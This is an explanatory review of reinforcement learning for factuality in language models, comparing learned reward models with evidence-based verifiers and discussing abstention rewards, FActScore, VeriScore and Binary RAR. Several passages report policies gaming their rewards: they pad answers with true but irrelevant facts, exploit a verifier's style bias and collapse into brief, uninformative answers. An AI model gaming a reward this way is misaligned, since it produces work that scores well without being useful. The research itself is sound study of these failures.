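# Learned reward models versus ground-truth verifiers in reinforcement learning for factuality

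## What factuality training rewards and where the correctness signal comes from

Reinforcement learning for factuality trains large language models to state fewer falsehoods. The model answers questions, a scoring procedure rates each answer for truth, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some researchers score answers with an external verifier, which checks each answer against a reference answer or retrieved documents. Others use a learned reward model, which is trained to predict whether an answer is correct and uses no outside evidence when it scores. Checking facts is slow and costly, but a reward model that works without evidence may make the same mistakes as the model it scores.

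Such errors are called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked an open model three times for the lead author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Following earlier work, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, separate factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the user's text or instructions. Factuality training targets the first kind.

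Many of these errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model has gaps in its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the hallucination rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even when the text contains no errors. OpenAI's companion page to the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that a finished system can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which means declining to answer or leaving out a claim when it is uncertain.

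### Claims, precision and recall

A grader can mark a short answer right or wrong as a whole. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so researchers first break them into claims, each a single checkable statement. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes.

Two measures then describe the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, define them as follows:

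- Factual precision = true claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer
- Factual recall = relevant true facts that the answer states ÷ all relevant true facts

An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them true and relevant, has a precision of 0.8. If 40 relevant facts exist, its recall is 0.4. Computing precision only requires checking the claims in the answer, but computing recall requires a complete list of the facts it should contain, which nobody has for an open-ended question. Practical rewards therefore approximate recall with measures such as the number of correct claims or the share of a prepared checklist that the answer covers.

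If training rewards precision but not recall, the best answer is the single claim the model is most confident in. Adding a claim that is true with probability p to an answer with expected precision P raises expected precision only if p is greater than P. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) saw this tendency towards short answers when they optimised only for factuality, and the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed responses.

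### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and the reward is the number that the scoring procedure assigns to an answer. Much recent work on factuality uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that repeats four steps.

1. The policy writes a group of different answers to the same question.
2. The scoring procedure gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference, which some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, is the answer's advantage.
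4. An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Two limits keep the updates small. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. A penalty also grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the model training started from. This penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

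Training compares each answer's reward with those of the others in its group, so only differences in reward have any effect. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a group of two answers, one an abstention and the other a hallucination. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, both receive −1 and have an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the comparison. If the reward for abstaining is 0 instead, the group average is −0.5. The abstention is then above average and the hallucination below, so the update favours abstaining. In a group with two correct answers and one abstention, the average is about 0.67, so the abstention is below average and the update favours answering.

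### Why imitating correct answers can teach guessing

The usual way to turn a base model into an assistant is to train it to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning. It is not obvious why imitating correct answers should cause hallucinations, or why reinforcement learning should help. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, offered an explanation in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*).

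According to the account of the lecture in The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman treated the model's parametric knowledge as a kind of graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches the model to use. Suppose the training data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to answer from the graph. If the data also contain a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", and that fact is missing from the graph, the model learns to produce answers the graph doesn't contain, even though the target is correct. Training can also teach a model to withhold facts that are in the graph.

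The people who write the training answers don't know what the model knows, so they cannot avoid teaching it to state facts it doesn't know or to withhold facts it does. Copying a stronger model's answers doesn't help either, because that model's knowledge will differ. Schulman proposes using imitation to show the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so, since the reward is based on answers the model itself produced.

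Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a longer written version of the argument, adds that training can't reinforce "I don't know" if the policy never writes it, so some supervised examples of abstaining may have to come first. Goldberg also says the reward should be high for correct answers, medium to low for abstaining, and strongly negative for errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of three-valued reward back to a 2019 paper on question answering by Godin and colleagues.

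One reader of Goldberg's post objected that if fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, it might store the new fact. Goldberg partly anticipates this, arguing that memorising one question and its answer does little harm, and that the trouble comes when the model generalises the habit of answering. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which supervised models hallucinated less than models trained with human feedback. That is evidence against any claim that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination by itself, but weaker evidence against a reward for correctness, because the human feedback of the time rewarded approval, or in Schulman's words "what's convincing, what sounds right".

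Direct experiments give the argument some support. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three versions of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by counting how many of 12 answers sampled from the base model were wrong. The first version was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" only on unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and its rate of abstaining did not depend on familiarity. A model's response to questions beyond its knowledge thus appears to depend on the answers it was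 trained to imitate for such questions.

Fine-tuning can also cause hallucination by making new facts interfere with similar old ones, according to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). Kaplan and colleagues taught models up to a million invented facts that assigned places to countries. Some of the places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. At a million facts, accuracy on real facts that the model had already known fell by 39 percentage points with the city-like names and by no more than 4 points with the identifiers. If fine-tuning only taught a habit of answering, both sets should have done similar damage. The experiment measured accuracy only on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so it leaves open how much guessing on unknown questions comes from imitation.

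### When abstaining pays

How often a policy should abstain follows from the numbers in the reward. Kang and colleagues, in one experiment, gave +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the policy's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for answering is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected reward for answering is 5p − 3. This is greater than 0, the reward for abstaining, when p exceeds 0.6. If abstaining instead earns −3, the same as a wrong answer, then answering has the higher expected reward for any p above zero, so even a wild guess is better rewarded on average than admitting ignorance.

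In general, let C be the reward for a correct answer, W the reward for a wrong one and A the reward for abstaining, with C greater than W. Answering pays when

p > (A − W) / (C − W).

The threshold is the relative position of the abstention reward between the reward for a wrong answer and the reward for a correct one. Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold.

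| Reward scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, abstention free | +2 | −3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Kang and colleagues, abstention penalised | +2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues, three-valued | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wei and colleagues, two-valued | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kalai and colleagues, stated target t | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 | t |

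The table includes ordinary accuracy because most benchmarks use it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question state a confidence target t and the matching penalty for errors. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points; *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects the preprint's figure of 2. The same four authors later argued against accuracy-based grading in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

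Trained models move in the direction that the formula predicts. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, policies that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more often as questions became less familiar, while policies that could abstain without penalty abstained more often. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B under both of their schemes and tested it on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, without access to documents. With the two-valued reward, it answered 42.8% of questions correctly and 57.2% wrongly, and never abstained. With the three-valued reward, correct answers fell by about 4 percentage points to 38.7%, wrong answers fell by about 41 points to 16.3%, and the model abstained on the remaining 45%.

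The threshold describes the best decision for a policy that can tell how likely it is to be right. As Terven and colleagues note, the reward supplies an incentive but does not guarantee that self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-14B under four variants of reinforcement learning, with rewards tied to a stated threshold, and found no consistent gains from the changes they tested. Each run used only 504 questions, so the result shows that a correct incentive may not be enough in small runs, but it does not rule out success in larger ones.

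The same arithmetic applies to each claim in a long answer. If a true claim earns 2 points, a false claim loses 3 and an omitted claim scores zero, the policy should include a claim when its probability of being true exceeds 0.6. Unlike a reward for precision alone, this scheme does not discourage long answers if the model is confident enough of each claim.

### Where ground truth enters

These calculations assume that answers are scored by an oracle, an idealised verifier that is never wrong. Real training relies on approximations. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the abstract of a later talk, Schulman (2023) explains that training from human feedback relies on a chain of stand-ins for the real goal, and that every link can move the outcome further from what the developers wanted. Factuality training has a similar chain. A reference answer or an encyclopedia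 stands in for the truth, a verifier's verdict for a careful reading of that source, and, in some methods, a reward model's prediction for the verdict.

Correctness labels can enter this process when developers train a reward model and when the scoring procedure rates the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. This allows three main arrangements.

Under the first arrangement, a verifier checks the policy's answers throughout training. For short answers, this can be simple. Terven and colleagues compare each answer with a list of accepted ones, while Wei and colleagues have a model judge correctness. For long answers, Chen and colleagues extract the claims from each response, search the web for evidence and use a language model to judge whether the evidence supports each claim. This judge is also a trained model, but its verdict is based on documents from outside both the policy and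 the judge.

Other developers use labels only to train a reward model, which then scores outputs on its own. Kang and colleagues sampled biographies and plot summaries from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and labelled the facts in them with FActScore, an automated checking pipeline. They then trained a reward model on those labels and used its predictions as the reward. This method still needs labels, but far fewer, because reinforcement learning typically uses much more data than training a reward model does. Kang and colleagues also considered how well such a model judges questions beyond its own knowledge when deciding how to collect their data.

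Li and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, use a similar method with an extra component. Their base model answers each question eight times. A second model extracts the claims, and a verifier checks each claim against ten passages retrieved from a copy of Wikipedia. They put the supported claims into a checklist for that question, and train a reward model for truthfulness on both the supported and refuted claims. During reinforcement learning, they use the checklist to measure how many verified facts the policy covers, and the reward model to score the policy's claims, including those not on any checklist. They retrieve nothing at this stage, but every reward that uses the checklist still depends on the earlier verification.

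The remaining arrangement uses no correctness labels at any stage. The reward comes from the model's own judgements, its confidence, or the consistency of its answers. One such signal, P(True), comes from showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the words "True" and "False".

Different arrangements can produce scores that look the same. Terven and colleagues, who used P(True) to filter finished answers, tested the raw score, a version adjusted with 500 labelled examples, and a separate scorer trained on 8,000. All three take a question and a candidate answer and return a probability, but only the raw score uses no labels.

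The phrase "without ground truth" therefore needs care, because people often apply it to methods whose reward model scores alone during reinforcement learning but was trained on correctness labels. Li and colleagues, for example, say that their reward signals come entirely from the base model's internal knowledge and that their training uses no external retrieval. Both descriptions fit the reinforcement learning stage. But during preparation, they check the base model's claims against Wikipedia, and the results determine which claims the reward model learns to treat as true.

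## The case for checking answers against outside evidence during training

A verifier that checks every answer during training needs references or documents for each question. The main reason to collect them is that a reward based on the model's own knowledge cannot distinguish a false belief from a true one held with equal confidence. Suppose a base model has learned the wrong birth year for a minor novelist. It gives the same year every time, so a reward for consistency is high. When asked whether the year is correct, it assigns a high probability to "True", so a reward based on P(True) is also high. Either reward would make the error more likely, whereas a verifier using an encyclopedia entry with the right year would penalize it.

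Correctness labels collected before training partly address this argument. They provide outside evidence about the claims they cover, and a reward model may learn from them which kinds of claim are usually wrong. But if no label concerned the novelist, the reward model can rely only on its own memory, and it often starts from the same base model as the policy.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured how lenient a model can be when it judges from memory. ChatGPT assessed each claim in biographies it had written. Without documents, it accepted 90.1% of the claims, while human annotators using Wikipedia found support for only 58.3%. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, it accepted 65.1%. For biographies by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, ChatGPT accepted 82.1% of claims from memory and 47.6% with passages, while the annotators found support for 42.5%. Nobody had trained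 ChatGPT to spot its own errors, so the result is stronger evidence against untrained self-assessment than against a reward model trained on labels.

Training may not remove an error even when the verifier judges it correctly. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) show that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, a policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets no training signal to change it. In GRPO, every answer in the group then has the same reward, so every advantage is zero. The verifier can only help if the policy sometimes produces a better response, such as the right answer or an abstention.

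### Short answers with known references

The simplest outside check compares a short answer with a reference answer. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues use a language model to make this comparison and apply the three-valued reward described earlier. The TruthRL results discussed above came from a policy without retrieved documents. When Llama 3.1 8B received retrieved documents with each question, training cut its wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct ones from 48.8% to 56.6%.

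The policy was trained only on CRAG but also tested on three other question sets. Across all four sets, with documents, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, but correct answers also fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%, so the policy mainly learned when to abstain. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the policy with documents abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them.

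Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. By the threshold formula, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 make answering worthwhile above a confidence of 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. The policy responded as the formula predicts:

| Reward for abstaining | Answer when confidence exceeds | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
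| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it produces the highest "truthfulness score". That score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention also counts as 0 in it. A medical service, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than no answer, could reasonably choose a reward of 0.5.

There is also some evidence that judgements become outdated as the policy changes. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if all 256 were wrong. Adding a reward of +1 for abstaining on those questions lowered the truthfulness score from 37.2 to 32.7. They argue that a fixed record cannot reflect changes in the policy's knowledge during training. In their tests, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of better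 and worse answers, left 43.7% of answers wrong. Refreshing the pairs over several rounds reduced this to 29.5% at best, but another round raised it to 33.9%. These results favour scoring the policy's current answers, but a learned reward model can do that too, so they support only part of the case for an external verifier.

The verifier has to be good enough to train on. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model verifier with a simple rule-based one, wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the policy gave almost no correct answers and abstained on nearly all the remaining questions. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording could have this effect, since it can make answering earn less reward on average than abstaining.

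### Turning a long answer into a score

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer. Researchers instead check its claims one at a time, using procedures that began as evaluation methods. FActScore, which Min and colleagues designed for biographies, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.
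2. A retriever finds relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim.
3. A language model reads the passages and judges whether the claim is true or false.
4. The score is the answer's factual precision, with support in Wikipedia standing in for truth.

A model's FActScore is the average over the questions it answers, so abstentions do not affect it. The score measures how well a chosen source supports the model's claims, an approach Min and colleagues prefer to using a single global standard of truth. It gives every claim equal weight and assumes that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, but debatable subjects do not.

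*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the procedure to a wider range of answers. FActScore splits everything in a text into claims, including opinions and figures of speech that no document could confirm. It can also produce claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which cannot be checked unless "he" is identified. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to those from SAFE, another claim-checking method, 93% of the time.

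VeriScore uses each claim it extracts as a Google query, and a language model judges the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. The model labels the claim "supported" or "unsupported", and "unsupported" includes claims that the results neither confirm nor contradict. When annotators checked 320 claims by hand, the search results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. A policy trained on VeriScore can therefore lose credit for true claims that the search does not confirm.

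VeriScore also includes an approximate measure of recall. If an answer contains N claims, of which S are supported, then

P = S / N,  R = min(S / K, 1),  F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims across all the tested models' answers to the same kind of question. Suppose K is 32. An answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of about 0.62. An answer whose one claim is supported has perfect precision but an F1@K of only 0.06. VeriScore is still used as a main measure of factuality, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5.

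### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

A factuality checker that takes several minutes per answer is usable for evaluation but too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every answer the policy writes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta rebuilt VeriScore to run inside the training loop. The original processes each answer largely in sequence. Their version sends all the sentences to the claim extractor in one batch, runs the web searches in parallel and judges all the claims in another batch. This cut the average time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, though the language models that extracted and judged the claims ran on 32 high-end GPUs.

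A policy can still game a faster score. Rewarding precision alone favours short answers. Rewarding the number of correct facts as well counters this, but the policy can then raise its score by adding true statements that have little to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It correctly described him as an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

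Their reward therefore has three parts. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, it is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B.

The first part is a slightly adjusted precision, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. This term discourages irrelevant answers. λ sets the weight on detail, and μ sets the weight on relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

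The experiments tested several combinations on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures below are averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
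| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Without the relevance term, the policy produced more supported claims and had higher precision, but its answers did worse when GPT-4o judged them. Adding only the detail term made them do even worse. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues examined the answers and found that the policy was padding them with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Choosing a reward by factuality scores alone would have led them to the one that produced the least useful answers.

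Even with the precision reward alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, so the table does not show the shortening they warn about. One possible reason is the "+1" in the denominator, which they added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer consisting of one correct claim scores 0.5 and an answer consisting of 50 correct claims scores 0.98, so this version of precision already penalises very short answers.

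The main model uses the precision and relevance terms and sets λ to zero, so it has no explicit reward for detail. Its precision rose by 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. The gain was largest on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions checked by people, where precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%.

DPO reached almost the same average precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The DPO pairs reflected precision and length but not relevance, so this comparison changes both the training method and the training signal. A fairer comparison is with online training on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Online training therefore seems to explain part of the advantage, and the relevance term seems to explain the rest.

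Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human validation, citing its cost. They trained and tested the policy with versions of VeriScore, so the policy may have learned some of VeriScore's quirks along with better factuality. They used different language models for training and testing to reduce this risk.

### Passing or failing the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). A language model reads the question, the whole answer and a set of retrieved passages, and looks for contradictions between the answer and the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 if it finds none. Scoring is two to four times faster than with VeriScore because the model doesn't extract claims separately. To save more time, they collected up to ten web pages for each training question in advance,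 so the verifier searches only a small local store during training.

They give several reasons for preferring a binary score to a continuous one. A score that can rise by small amounts allows the policy to earn credit through changes of style that happen to please the claim extractor or the judge. A continuous score also passes on more noise from retrieval and verification. The arithmetic of GRPO shows how much this can matter. Suppose two answers are equally accurate but an unreliable judge gives them 0.80 and 0.82. In versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if one answer had been entirely true and the other entirely false. If both answers pass a binary check, both advantages are zero. (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a version without that division.)

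A binary reward also has the weakness of strongly favouring saying less. If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of passing and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims passes about 60% of the time and one with 20 claims about 36% of the time. An abstention always passes, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer, while an error earns 0. The threshold formula therefore gives a threshold of 100%, which means the reward never favours answering over abstaining.

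The penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages the policy from giving brief, uninformative answers. The reference model answers most questions at length, so the policy can raise its reward with the least drift by keeping its high-confidence answers and changing the rest. In one test, the policy collapsed into brief, uninformative answers with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The right value seems to depend on the model, since the main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without losing answer quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general skills.

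Researchers compared Binary RAR with two other rewards on Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong claims in long answers, or the percentage of questions answered wrongly when the answers are short. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

| Training reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval score |
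|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| General quality, rated by a language model | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Long answers became less accurate under a general-quality reward that had no access to evidence. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's quality rating by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. This supports checking answers against outside evidence, though the judge was rating overall quality rather than truth in particular.

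Binary RAR's advantage over VeriScore on long answers is small, about 3 points. The difference in answer quality is larger, but that comparison is somewhat unfair to continuous rewards because it used VeriScore alone, without the relevance term that restored the win rate in the Meta experiments. These results don't show that Binary RAR would beat VeriScore with that term added.

A binary score is also not enough by itself. Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a cut-off of 0.5, and answer quality still fell. When they kept the whole-answer check but asked for a rating from 0 to 10, the policy learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The best results required both a binary score and a judgement of the whole answer.

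After training, the policy was more selective about the claims it made. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the policy abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When instructed to answer every question, it was 20.6% accurate, compared with 20.2% before training. As with TruthRL without documents, the checks had far more effect on which claims the policy made than on its factual knowledge.

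Rewarding the absence of contradictions apparently reduced unsupported claims as well, even though an invented detail that no retrieved page mentions earns full reward. Contradictions made up only a small share of the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators could not confirm, but hallucination rates fell sharply in the tests of long answers, which counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it.

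### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer can be less factual than their ordinary counterparts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found support for 44.7% of the claims in answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. Rewarding only the final answer may contribute to the problem, because it reinforces false statements in the reasoning whenever the answer is right. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) makes this criticism of TruthRL and similar methods.

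Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. To reduce these errors, they check each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence is neutral, as with filler such as "Wait". The reward for the whole output is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

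The method then adjusts the advantage within each output. If an output has an advantage of +0.8 but the evidence contradicts one of its sentences, the words in that sentence get −0.8, so training makes them less likely while reinforcing the rest. In a below-average output, supported sentences get a positive advantage instead of a negative one. This can also keep training from stalling when every answer in a group is wrong, because wrong answers can still differ in how much of their reasoning the evidence supports.

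Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy on HaluEval, which tests whether the model recognises factually correct answers, rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Some of this improvement probably comes from reinforcement learning in general, because they started from a base model without instruction training. But on HaluEval, the method also beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same data and a version that added the sentence scores to the reward without adjusting individual sentences.

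*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) provides more mixed evidence. It splits the model's reasoning into atomic facts, checks each one against a knowledge base and adds the fraction supported to the reward. The reward also includes +2 for a correct final answer, +1 for a refusal, −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for correct formatting. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose by about the same amount, from 20.3% to 40.7%, and correct answers stayed at about 1.7%.

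Ren and colleagues also trained with parts of the reward removed. With the formatting reward alone, 74.0% of answers on SimpleQA were wrong. Adding the check on reasoning raised this to 80.7%, perhaps because that combination gives no credit for refusing, so the policy has no reason not to guess. Adding instead the answer reward, which credits correct answers and refusals, lowered it to 60.7%. Using all three lowered it to 57.7%, or nine fewer wrong answers in a test of 300. On a Chinese version of the test, 58.3% of answers were wrong with the full reward, compared with 41.0% without the reasoning check. In these experiments, the answer reward accounted for most of the improvement, and checking the reasoning did not consistently improve the answers.

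## The case for labelling once and then scoring from the model's own knowledge

Outside checks mostly changed which claims the trained models made, and changed what they knew much less. Some researchers conclude that the reward doesn't need fresh evidence for every answer. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out knowledge the base model already has, the reward only needs to distinguish what that model reliably knows from what it makes up. Developers can check one large batch of the base model's claims, train a reward model on the results, and then use it to score answers without evidence.

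### What training does to factual knowledge

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can improve a model's recall of facts. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions without written reasoning, and based the reward only on whether the answer was correct. They also removed any test question about a fact in the training set, so memorising the training answers could not help. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers changed each model's accuracy by less than 3 points.

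To find the source of the additional correct answers, the researchers drew up to 256 answers to each question before and after training. With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap had narrowed substantially by 256 attempts, so the original models could usually produce the same facts given enough attempts. Training had mainly turned correct answers that the models rarely gave into their most likely answers. On SimpleQA, where all three models started at around 4% or 5%, training brought no meaningful improvement.

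Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated access to facts already seen in pretraining from exposure to new ones. They searched a large text corpus to estimate how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appear together in pretraining data. They then trained Qwen3-8B on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, and tested it on questions where they often did. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, and the model had failed every question in both before training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 0.96% for supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

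The starting figure is zero because Zhang and colleagues chose only questions that the model had missed three times. The model would get a few of those right by luck on another try, but the low supervised result suggests that luck explains little of the gain. The model still could not recall about 90% of these apparently familiar facts.

The experiment also supports scoring the policy's current answers. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct answers sampled once, before training, accuracy reached only 2.4%. Drawing new answers from the policy as it changed raised this to 9.6%, nearly as high as with full reinforcement learning. A reward therefore has to be practical to compute for new answers throughout training, which is the main practical advantage of a reward model that needs no searches.

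Both experiments support the claim that training brings out existing knowledge, but they used reference answers to compute the reward, so they don't show that a reward without references would bring out as much. One of Yang and colleagues' results suggests that it might not. They grouped questions by how often the original model had answered them correctly in 128 attempts, then trained separate models on different groups. Training only on the questions it had never answered correctly, about 18% of the data, recovered 83% of the full improvement. Training on an equally large set of questions that it usually answered correctly recovered only 31%.

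Correct answers to the hardest questions occasionally appeared during training, and the reward reinforced them. This works only if the scoring procedure recognises a rare correct answer. When Yang and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with exact text matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently, Llama's accuracy reached only 32.1% instead of 46.4%. A reward model that relies on what the base model usually says could make a similar mistake by scoring the model's usual wrong answer above its rare correct one.

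### Whether a model's activations separate true from false

A reward model that scores without evidence needs some internal signal of which statements are true. In Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, the researchers looked for one by comparing what a model's outputs reveal with what its activations reveal. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct answer if it was missing, and measured knowledge as

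K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

If a question has 2 correct and 50 incorrect answers, there are 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and a method that scores the correct answer higher in 80 of them has a K of 0.8. The researchers computed K for scores based on the model's outputs, including P(True) and the probability of writing the answer, and for a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The probe had a higher K in all three models they tested, by an average of 40% in relative terms, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

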